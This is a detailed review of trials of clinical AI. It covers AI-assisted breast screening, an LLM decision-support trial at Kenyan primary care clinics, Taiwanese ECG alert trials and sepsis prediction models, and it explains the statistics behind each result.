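The types of cancer found give a partial answer. Cancers in situ, which have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began, are a common source of overdiagnosis because many never become invasive. Radiologists found 68 with AI and 45 without it. Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the additional ones were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive, and that the number in the lowest grade did not increase. Among invasive cancers, the AI group had 21 more of the aggressive subtypes, but the largest increase by grade was in the lowest grade, which rose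 from 67 to 100.

Later screening rounds could help to settle whether the AI mostly finds cancers early or mostly finds harmless ones. Early detection should leave fewer cancers for radiologists to find at the next round, whereas detecting harmless ones would not. Lång and colleagues raise the possibility of early detection, noting that a more sensitive test often finds a backlog of cancers when a service first uses it.

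### Detection in other countries

Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists using Vara MG, another AI image reader, saw a "normal" tag on scans that the AI rated very unlikely to show cancer. An alert prompted them to look again only after they had cleared a scan that the AI rated highly suspicious.

The cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 per 1,000 women instead of 5.7, and recalls did not increase. But in situ cancers accounted for more than half of the gain. They rose by 67.6%, while the 7.8% rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI, and used it more often on scans it rated normal. The researchers, who included staff of the company that makes the AI, adjusted for this statistically.

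The alerts were fairly efficient. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result, or about one for every 11 alerts. Reading the scans tagged normal was much less productive, with 20 cancers found among 154,891 scans. At the average of 39 seconds per scan, that is about 84 hours of reading for each cancer. The cost rule is meant for judging whether that is a good use of a radiologist's time.

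In most other studies, detection rose or held steady with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes a Korean study in which single radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI. In another Swedish study, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after a Danish region introduced AI into routine screening, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell by about a third. That was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

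A US study at Johns Hopkins Medicine found no significant gain after the AI tool Transpara was introduced, Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. The study compared 21,630 women screened in 2022 and 2023, before Transpara, with 24,520 screened in 2024 and 2025, after it was introduced. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women before and 7.0 after, and recalled 12.3% of women before and 12.8% after. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each scan, so there was no second reading for AI to replace.

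The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from about 17% fewer cancers detected to 30% more. The radiologists also used tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image and may have left less for the AI to add. However, Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection*, reports that AI improved detection in a retrospective study of more than 100,000 tomosynthesis scans.

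### Choosing and maintaining the threshold

A Scottish study shows how much results depend on the way a service uses the same AI. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran a system called Mia on the scans of 10,889 women in 2023. Two radiologists read every scan as usual and found 106 cancers. Other readers reviewed the 1,345 scans that the radiologists had cleared but Mia had flagged, which led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 more cancers. The researchers then simulated other arrangements, whose thresholds varied.

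| Use of the AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 1 fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Replaces the second reader only when it and the first see no cancer | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Flags scans that two readers have cleared | 11 more | +11.3% | +6% |
| Combines the previous two | 11 more | −0.8% | −31% |

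A service that is severely short of radiologists might choose the first row, and one that mainly wants to find more cancers might choose the third or fourth. Only the third row describes what actually happened. The others assume that radiologists would read as carefully if they knew an AI was the second reader, which may be optimistic.

In Spain, researchers went further and had no radiologist read the scans that AI rated low-risk. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on the study, which included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%. With tomosynthesis, detection and recalls stayed about the same, which fits the US result.

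A threshold that works in one place or year may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a silent run of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The scans differed enough from the older ones used in testing that the threshold needed resetting. In Scotland, Mia flagged 14.6% of scans, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same centre with the same threshold. De Vries and colleagues suggest that new software on the mammography machines may have caused the increase.

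Updating the AI also changes what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Sorting should therefore be safer, because fewer cancers would go to a single reader. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the update may not help much with cancers that radiologists miss.

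An AI score can also identify women who need a different test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial, published in December 2026, among women with normal mammograms whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of what the researchers called "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high among women who also had an MRI as among those who did not. This suggests that MRI helps the women an AI selects, but not that the AI selects them better than another method would.

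Recruitment has begun in Britain for the next large trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years. The NHS invites women for screening every three years, so researchers could not fully count interval cancers until about 2032.

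## Advice during a primary care consultation: the Kenyan trial

Radiologists who read screening mammograms look for one disease, but an AI that advises primary care clinicians has to handle a range of conditions, which in a single hour may include a cold, a skin infection and a child's heart defect. The largest randomised test of this kind of advice took place at 16 clinics that the private company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), published in June 2026, reports the results.

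Clinical officers provide most of the care at these clinics. They complete a three-year diploma, then diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in richer countries, so a second opinion from software could help more there than in a hospital with many specialists.

### How AI Consult works

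AI Consult is built into Penda's electronic record system. As the clinical officer types notes, the software sends them, without the patient's name or contact details, to an LLM, which in the trial was a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. Written instructions direct the model to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines and define how serious a problem must be for each colour of alert. Green means the model found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. The clinical officer can copy parts of the advice into the notes, change the plan or ignore the advice.

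NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. She finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says they are rarely wrong.

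An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in 47% of visits, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, and some skipped it when they felt confident about the case. The version in the trial gave advice automatically.

### How the trial measured treatment failure

PATH (2025), the global health organisation that sponsored the trial, hoped that AI Consult would reduce missed diagnoses and spare patients unnecessary repeat visits. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients, excluding emergencies and routine visits such as vaccinations. In this cluster-randomised trial, they randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients. AI Consult was on for 52 officers and off for 51.

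The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or other higher-level facility, or experienced a safety problem. Safety problems ranged from a missed diagnosis or inappropriate prescription to death. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and two independent Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event. Neither the callers nor the reviewers knew which patients' clinicians had used AI.

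This outcome suits primary care because it applies to almost any illness, but it combines very different events. A second visit for a lingering cough counts as much as a death. A missed diagnosis is partly a process measure, since it may not have harmed the patient. Some return visits may reflect good care, such as when a clinical officer has told a parent to bring a child back if the fever lasts.

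### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, the odds ratio is close to the failure rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The estimates therefore correspond to about 8% more failures with AI before adjustment and about 23% fewer after it.

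The adjustment accounted for the clinic and the clinical officer. At some clinics, one group had far more patients than the other. Zimmerman, the busiest, had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 with AI and 585 without. If Zimmerman's patients tended to be sicker, they would have raised the AI group's total even if the AI helped them. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

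| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of the AI group attend the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

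Differences between clinical officers could have had a similar effect. In the raw totals, an officer who saw several hundred patients counts much more than one who saw 30. The statistical model weights officers more equally, so a few busy officers with many treatment failures would affect the adjusted result less than the raw totals.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but a result that changes direction after adjustment deserves some caution. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but they are not independent of one another, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

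### What the interval rules out

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That would be an odds ratio of about 0.5, just outside the main interval. A second model gave an interval from 0.50 to 1.12, so a halving is unlikely but only barely excluded. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. These results fit well with either a reduction of a quarter or no reduction.

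The upper end of that range suggests that AI Consult did not cause many more treatment failures, but that conclusion depends on the adjustment. The unadjusted counts are compatible with about seven more failures per 1,000 patients, even before allowing for clustering.

Serious harm is harder to assess. Fourteen patients with AI and 17 without died or were admitted to hospital. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true risk could be much lower with AI or nearly twice as high. The article's abstract describes LLM assistance as safe, but its discussion more carefully states that finding no difference does not prove equal safety.

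NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That is a fair reading of the adjusted odds ratio, but few readers would guess from it that more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

### Notes, diagnoses and prescriptions

The family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. Clinical officers with AI were more likely to get a better rating for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), the completeness of their notes (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27) and their treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). These improvements are substantial. For example, if 70% of treatment plans were appropriate without AI, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that 80% were appropriate with it.

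Specific decisions changed much less. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without it. With AI, clinical officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked and started treatment in 17% of the new cases. Without it, the figures were 5.5% and 24%. All of these differences could be due to chance. The fever comparison included only 315 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement, but it is surprising that officers' prescribing did not change more clearly when their plans were rated better.

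Average spending on antibiotics was slightly lower with AI, at $3.71 per patient compared with $3.85 without it, an adjusted saving of 15 cents (4 to 25 cents). Since prescribing for fever did not change, Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinical officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. The LLM cost about four cents per patient, so the saving would more than cover its use, though not necessarily the cost of building and maintaining the software. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

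The tool did not slow the clinics much. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

### How clinical officers responded to red alerts

The physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also judged whether each clinical officer's response was justified.

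| Response to the advice | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 |

The physicians thought the clinical officer was wrong to follow only part of the advice or none of it in 701 cases, and wrong to follow all of it in just 15. Under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance, at least for the most urgent alerts. Some of the 701 decisions may have been more sensible than they appeared, because a patient might have refused a test or been unable to pay for it. The review covered only red alerts, so it does not measure how often the tool displayed green for a dangerous mistake.

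The earlier version had a similar problem. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked GPT-4o for advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing afterwards. Clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice.

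That contrast is alarming but probably exaggerated. In many of the cases that reviewers considered most serious, the LLM had not flagged a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan.

### Whether better notes mean better care

Reviewers who read notes after a visit can miss anything the clinician did not notice or write down. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) raised this objection to earlier research, including a study at Penda, and designed an experiment to avoid the problem.

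The experiment ran from January to May 2025 at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, whose training focuses on outreach and basic care, examined patients and wrote treatment plans. They then received comments from an LLM and could revise their plans. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

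After seeing the advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found that slightly fewer of the revised plans were missing medicines, down 2.5 percentage points from 38%.

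For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also reviewed the written notes. They found that the share of plans with errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of only 3.6 points, again within the range of chance. The researchers had picked these cases because the on-site physicians saw serious potential harm or a large difference between the plans, so the figures don't describe typical patients. They do show that reviewers working from notes can find a large improvement when the physicians who examined the patients find little or none.

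The academic physicians were not necessarily wrong. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have had reason to doubt that a particular patient would benefit from more aggressive treatment. However, laboratory tests provided little evidence that the LLM helped. After receiving its advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not detect more cases of any of the three conditions.

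An LLM that reads notes can spot a drug that does not fit the recorded diagnosis, but it cannot account for a symptom that nobody asked about. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, its advice improved, but the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

The Nigerian results may not apply directly to Penda. Clinical officers are trained to diagnose and treat a wider range of illness than the health workers in Kano, who also knew that their plans would not determine anyone's treatment. Even so, the Nigerian results are a good reason to doubt that better care explains all of the improvement in the Kenyan ratings.

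### How gains disappear between decision and outcome

Even if decisions at Penda improved, patients might not have done noticeably better. Many illnesses in primary care clear up on their own, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, explained in the University of Birmingham announcement. About 98% of patients treated without AI had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Clinical officers only partly followed much of the advice. Any benefit also depended on patients buying the medicine, taking it correctly and attending any referral.

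Fourteen days is also too short to see some benefits. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and a trial like this one would have recorded no treatment failure.

The table uses invented shares to show how quickly these losses add up for 1,000 patients, 20 of whom would have a treatment failure without AI.

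| Step | Share | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The first plan contains an important error | 30% | 300 |
| The AI points it out | 90% | 270 |
| The clinical officer corrects it | 40% | 108 |
| The patient follows the corrected plan | 75% | 81 |
| Treatment would otherwise have failed within 14 days | 5% | 4 |
| The correction prevents the failure | 50% | 2 |

Physicians reviewing the records would see 108 better plans, an improvement of nearly 11 percentage points. Research assistants phoning the patients would find 18 treatment failures instead of 20. Reviewing 2,000 records is enough to detect the improvement in plans reliably, but a trial of 9,000 patients would probably miss the reduction in treatment failures.

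### How many patients a trial would need

The number of patients needed depends on how common the outcome is and how much the AI changes it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the standard formula is:

Patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in the two groups. For a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives about 10,800 patients per group. The formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of patients required.

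A cluster-randomised trial needs more patients than the formula gives, so Agweyu and colleagues multiplied the formula's result by 1.5. The table uses the same multiplier for several possible effects and does not account for patients lost to follow-up.

| Change to detect | Patients per group before clustering | Total with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
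| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,400 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 219,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 164,000 |

The trial analysed 9,347 patients, which was enough to detect the halving in the first row. It had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. A fall of that size would still be an excellent result, because it would prevent a quarter of treatment failures for a few cents per patient. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence against such a benefit.

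The researchers considered extending the trial to look for a reduction in deaths and hospital admissions. PATH hired two independent academics, who calculated that this would require more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and one of the trial's researchers, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000. The researchers decided against extending the trial because of the cost and logistics.

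A smaller trial could detect a benefit if it enrolled patients who were more likely to do badly. If treatment failed for 10% of patients without AI, detecting the same reduction of a quarter would take about 2,000 patients per group, before adjusting for clustering. The results would apply less to the coughs and rashes common in most clinics, but the trial would test the tool where a better decision is most likely to matter. For long-term conditions, researchers could instead measure an outcome such as blood pressure several months later.

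### Limits and outside criticism

Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Clinical officers with and without AI worked in the same clinics and may have exchanged ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Penda already audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback, so there may have been fewer mistakes to correct than at a typical public clinic. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better than the version of GPT-4o they tested.

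Missing patients are a smaller concern. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. Those are tiny shares of the total, but each group had only about 100 treatment failures, so the result could shift if many of the missing patients had done badly.

Some of the trial's researchers worked for Penda, and two held stock options in it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no role in designing the trial or analysing the results. Independent physicians judged the outcomes without knowing who had used AI, which limited the scope for bias.

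Before the results came out, Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned against "premature celebration" of the tool in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026). He was responding to the attention given to an earlier Penda study that had reported fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. The trial largely supports his caution, since it again found better-rated decisions but no clear benefit to patients. Richard Riley, a statistician on the trial, said the results also need checking in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

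Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, praised it for going beyond simulated tests but told NPR he was most excited about access to care. An AI that drafted notes could let clinicians see more patients, and one that talked to patients directly might reach people who now wait a long time for a consultation. AI Consult only checked the work of clinicians whom patients were already seeing, so the trial cannot show how much an AI might help people who get no care at all.

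## Warnings about hospital patients at risk

In the Kenyan trial, only about one patient in 300 died or went into hospital within two weeks. Patients already in hospital are in much more danger, so a trial among them has a better chance of showing whether AI saves lives. Much of the AI for these patients alerts a clinician when a risk score crosses a threshold. A model calculates the score from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, or from the vital signs and test results in the patient's record. The clinician then has to work out what is wrong and do something that helps.

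### Why most alerts are false

Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 emergency and hospital visits at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The study set the threshold separately for each health system so that the model caught 60% of the patients who developed sepsis.

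| Health system | Developed sepsis | Specificity | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

The last column is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right. It depends on how common the condition is (its prevalence) as well as on the model:

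Positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Of every 10,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 180 developed sepsis, and the model flagged 108 of them. It also flagged about 393 of the other 9,820, so nearly four in five alerts were false despite a specificity of 96%. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of the alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

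The burden on staff also varied. Based on the numbers of visits and the study dates, the model would have flagged about 14 patients a day at MetroHealth, three of them correctly, and about 50 a day at Michigan, seven of them correctly.

Those figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can trigger repeated alerts. Counting every score above the threshold, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can greatly reduce the number of alerts by silencing further ones for eight hours after the first, but most of the remaining alerts are still false.

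Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without much thought, which is known as alert fatigue. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, cite research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already misses 40% of sepsis cases at this threshold. Hospitals can also base the threshold on workload, as in breast screening. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*.

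### The Taiwanese trial of ECG alerts

The best evidence that a warning can save lives comes from a randomised trial at two hospitals in Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15,965 patients cared for by 39 physicians. The patients needed an ECG for ordinary reasons, such as heart symptoms or planned surgery. The researchers randomised individual patients, so one physician could have patients in both groups.

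A model trained to predict death from any cause scored every ECG. Physicians in the alert group could see the AI's report and received a warning if the score was higher than 95% of scores in an earlier reference population. Hospital patients are sicker than that population, so about 9% of them scored above the threshold. Merschel (2023) reports in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* that the warnings arrived by text message within minutes. The researchers asked physicians to take the warnings seriously but left treatment decisions to them.

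The table combines the trial's results with figures from DeepLearning.AI's *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*.

| Result within 90 days | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients who died | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| High-risk patients who died | 16% | 23% |
| High-risk patients who died of heart disease | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 for all patients (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), a 17% reduction, though the interval only just excludes no effect. For patients with high-risk ECGs it was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, notes that the difference in effect between high-risk and other patients was statistically significant. Among patients the AI did not flag, the death rates work out to about 2.4% and 2.5%. The effect was confined to patients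 whose physicians received warnings, as one would expect if the warnings were responsible.

Seven fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients means one death prevented for every 14 patients flagged. Few hospital treatments prevent deaths at that rate, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. The fall in cardiac deaths is the least certain figure. There was roughly one cardiac death with alerts and 16 without, and the confidence interval runs from a 44% reduction to a 99% reduction. Most of the difference in total deaths among high-risk patients was in deaths from other causes.

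### How the alerts may have prevented deaths

High-risk patients received more intensive care when their physicians had the alerts. Chin Lin, who led the research, told Merschel that patients with less obvious signs of illness gained the most, because physicians would have given the others intensive care anyway. The trial could not establish which part of the more intensive care helped.

Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the study, suggested to Merschel that the benefit may have come from closer attention and more testing rather than from the AI's predictions. The alerts would still have worked, since their purpose is to attract attention, but a simpler alert might work as well. The AI's score was correlated with heart rate and with the Modified Early Warning Score, which nurses can calculate from routine observations. A trial comparing equal numbers of alerts from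 the AI and from that score would show how much the AI adds.

There are other reasons to repeat the trial. Physicians knew which patients had alerts. If intensive care beds were scarce, flagged patients may also have taken beds that would otherwise have gone to patients in the comparison group, which would make the measured benefit too large. Many of the researchers may also gain financially if the system is used outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

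The alerts seem to be good value if the benefit is real. *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* (Hsieh, Lin and colleagues) estimated average medical costs of $6,204 per patient with alerts and $5,803 without. That comes to $59,500 for each death prevented, although the uncertainty range ran from a small saving to $385,950.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, included no other randomised trial that reported lower mortality as its main result. The benefit may also depend on the hospital, because models that predict death often do worse away from where they were trained. Lin and colleagues report in a 2025 review that one such model had an AUC of 0.89 at its original hospital and 0.86 at a second, but only about 0.69 in two Brazilian datasets. Part of the drop may be because the Brazilian studies followed patients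 for longer.

### Alerts for a specific heart condition

Unlike a warning of death from any cause, some ECG alerts identify a particular condition for the physician to treat. The best-known trial of such an alert is EAGLE, a US study that Yao and colleagues published in 2021. Its AI checked ECGs for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Patients may have no symptoms at first, and an ultrasound scan of the heart can confirm the problem.

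The EAGLE trial randomised groups of primary care clinicians to work with or without the AI. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians with the AI received an email suggesting they consider a scan whenever a patient's result was positive. They received a reminder if they neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason. Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients in the AI group had a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction, compared with 1.6% in the other group. Among patients with a positive AI result, 19.5% in the AI group had a new diagnosis, compared with 14.5% in the other group.

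Researchers in Taiwan have since tested similar alerts. The table sets three of their trials beside EAGLE and the mortality trial.

| Alert | Change in care or diagnosis | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death | More intensive care for high-risk patients | 90-day deaths 3.6%, against 4.3% without alerts |
| Low ejection fraction, primary care (EAGLE) | New diagnoses 2.1%, against 1.6% | Main outcome was diagnosis |
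| Low ejection fraction, hospital | New diagnoses 1.5%, against 1.1% | No difference in 30-day deaths |
| Atrial fibrillation | Anticoagulants for 23.3%, against 12.0% | No significant difference in strokes or deaths |
| Heart attack | Blocked artery opened in 82 minutes, against 96 | Main outcome was time to treatment |

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the hospital trial of 13,631 patients treated by doctors who were not cardiologists. The alerts did not lead to more scans. Doctors ordered one for 231 of the 629 high-risk patients with alerts and 248 of the 583 without, but the scans found a low ejection fraction in 34% of the first group and 20% of the second. Doctors who received alerts consulted cardiologists more often, which may have helped them choose the right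 patients to scan.

With only about four more diagnoses per 1,000 patients, the trial was unlikely to show an effect on deaths within 30 days.

The alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, had a similar limitation. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) reports a cluster-randomised trial with nearly 18,000 patients, but the AI detected the condition in only 520 of them. Anticoagulants reduce the risk of stroke by stopping blood from clotting, but the alerts led to a prescription for only about one more patient in nine. That was far too few for a trial of this size to detect a reduction in strokes.

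Heart attack alerts went to the cardiologist on duty, who could open the blocked artery. Lin and colleagues report that 89.5% of these alerts were correct, compared with 12.9% for the ECG machine's conventional software. They suggest that this accuracy is partly why cardiologists responded even late at night. The time saved matters because faster treatment is associated with lower mortality, but the comparison included only 132 emergency patients.

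### Sepsis warnings in practice

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. When Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

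One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the alert may come too late to be useful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's performance was 87% overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to be AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than chance. The article also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

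The second version performed better on the visits that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. It did almost as well when they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. Among the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians appeared to recognise sepsis, depending on the health system. That leaves time to act, but the study was not designed to show whether patients did better. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

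Clinicians have paid much more attention to TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins University with nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 visits, about one in 15. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. To reduce false alarms, one hospital's version waited for a sign that an organ was failing, which probably delayed some alerts.

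### Confounding by clinicians' response

The main TREWS study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when confirmation came later or not at all. The relative reduction was 18.7%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these patients had an alert. The comparison is between patients whose clinicians responded promptly and those whose clinicians did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A well-staffed ward, for example, may do everything quickly, including confirming alerts.

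An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the alert has no effect on any patient, and 2,000 patients with sepsis are split equally between well-staffed and overstretched wards.

| Ward | Confirmed promptly | Mortality | Deaths after prompt confirmation | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 800 of 1,000 | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Overstretched | 400 of 1,000 | 20% | 80 | 120 |
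| Total | 1,200 of 2,000 | 15% | 160 | 140 |

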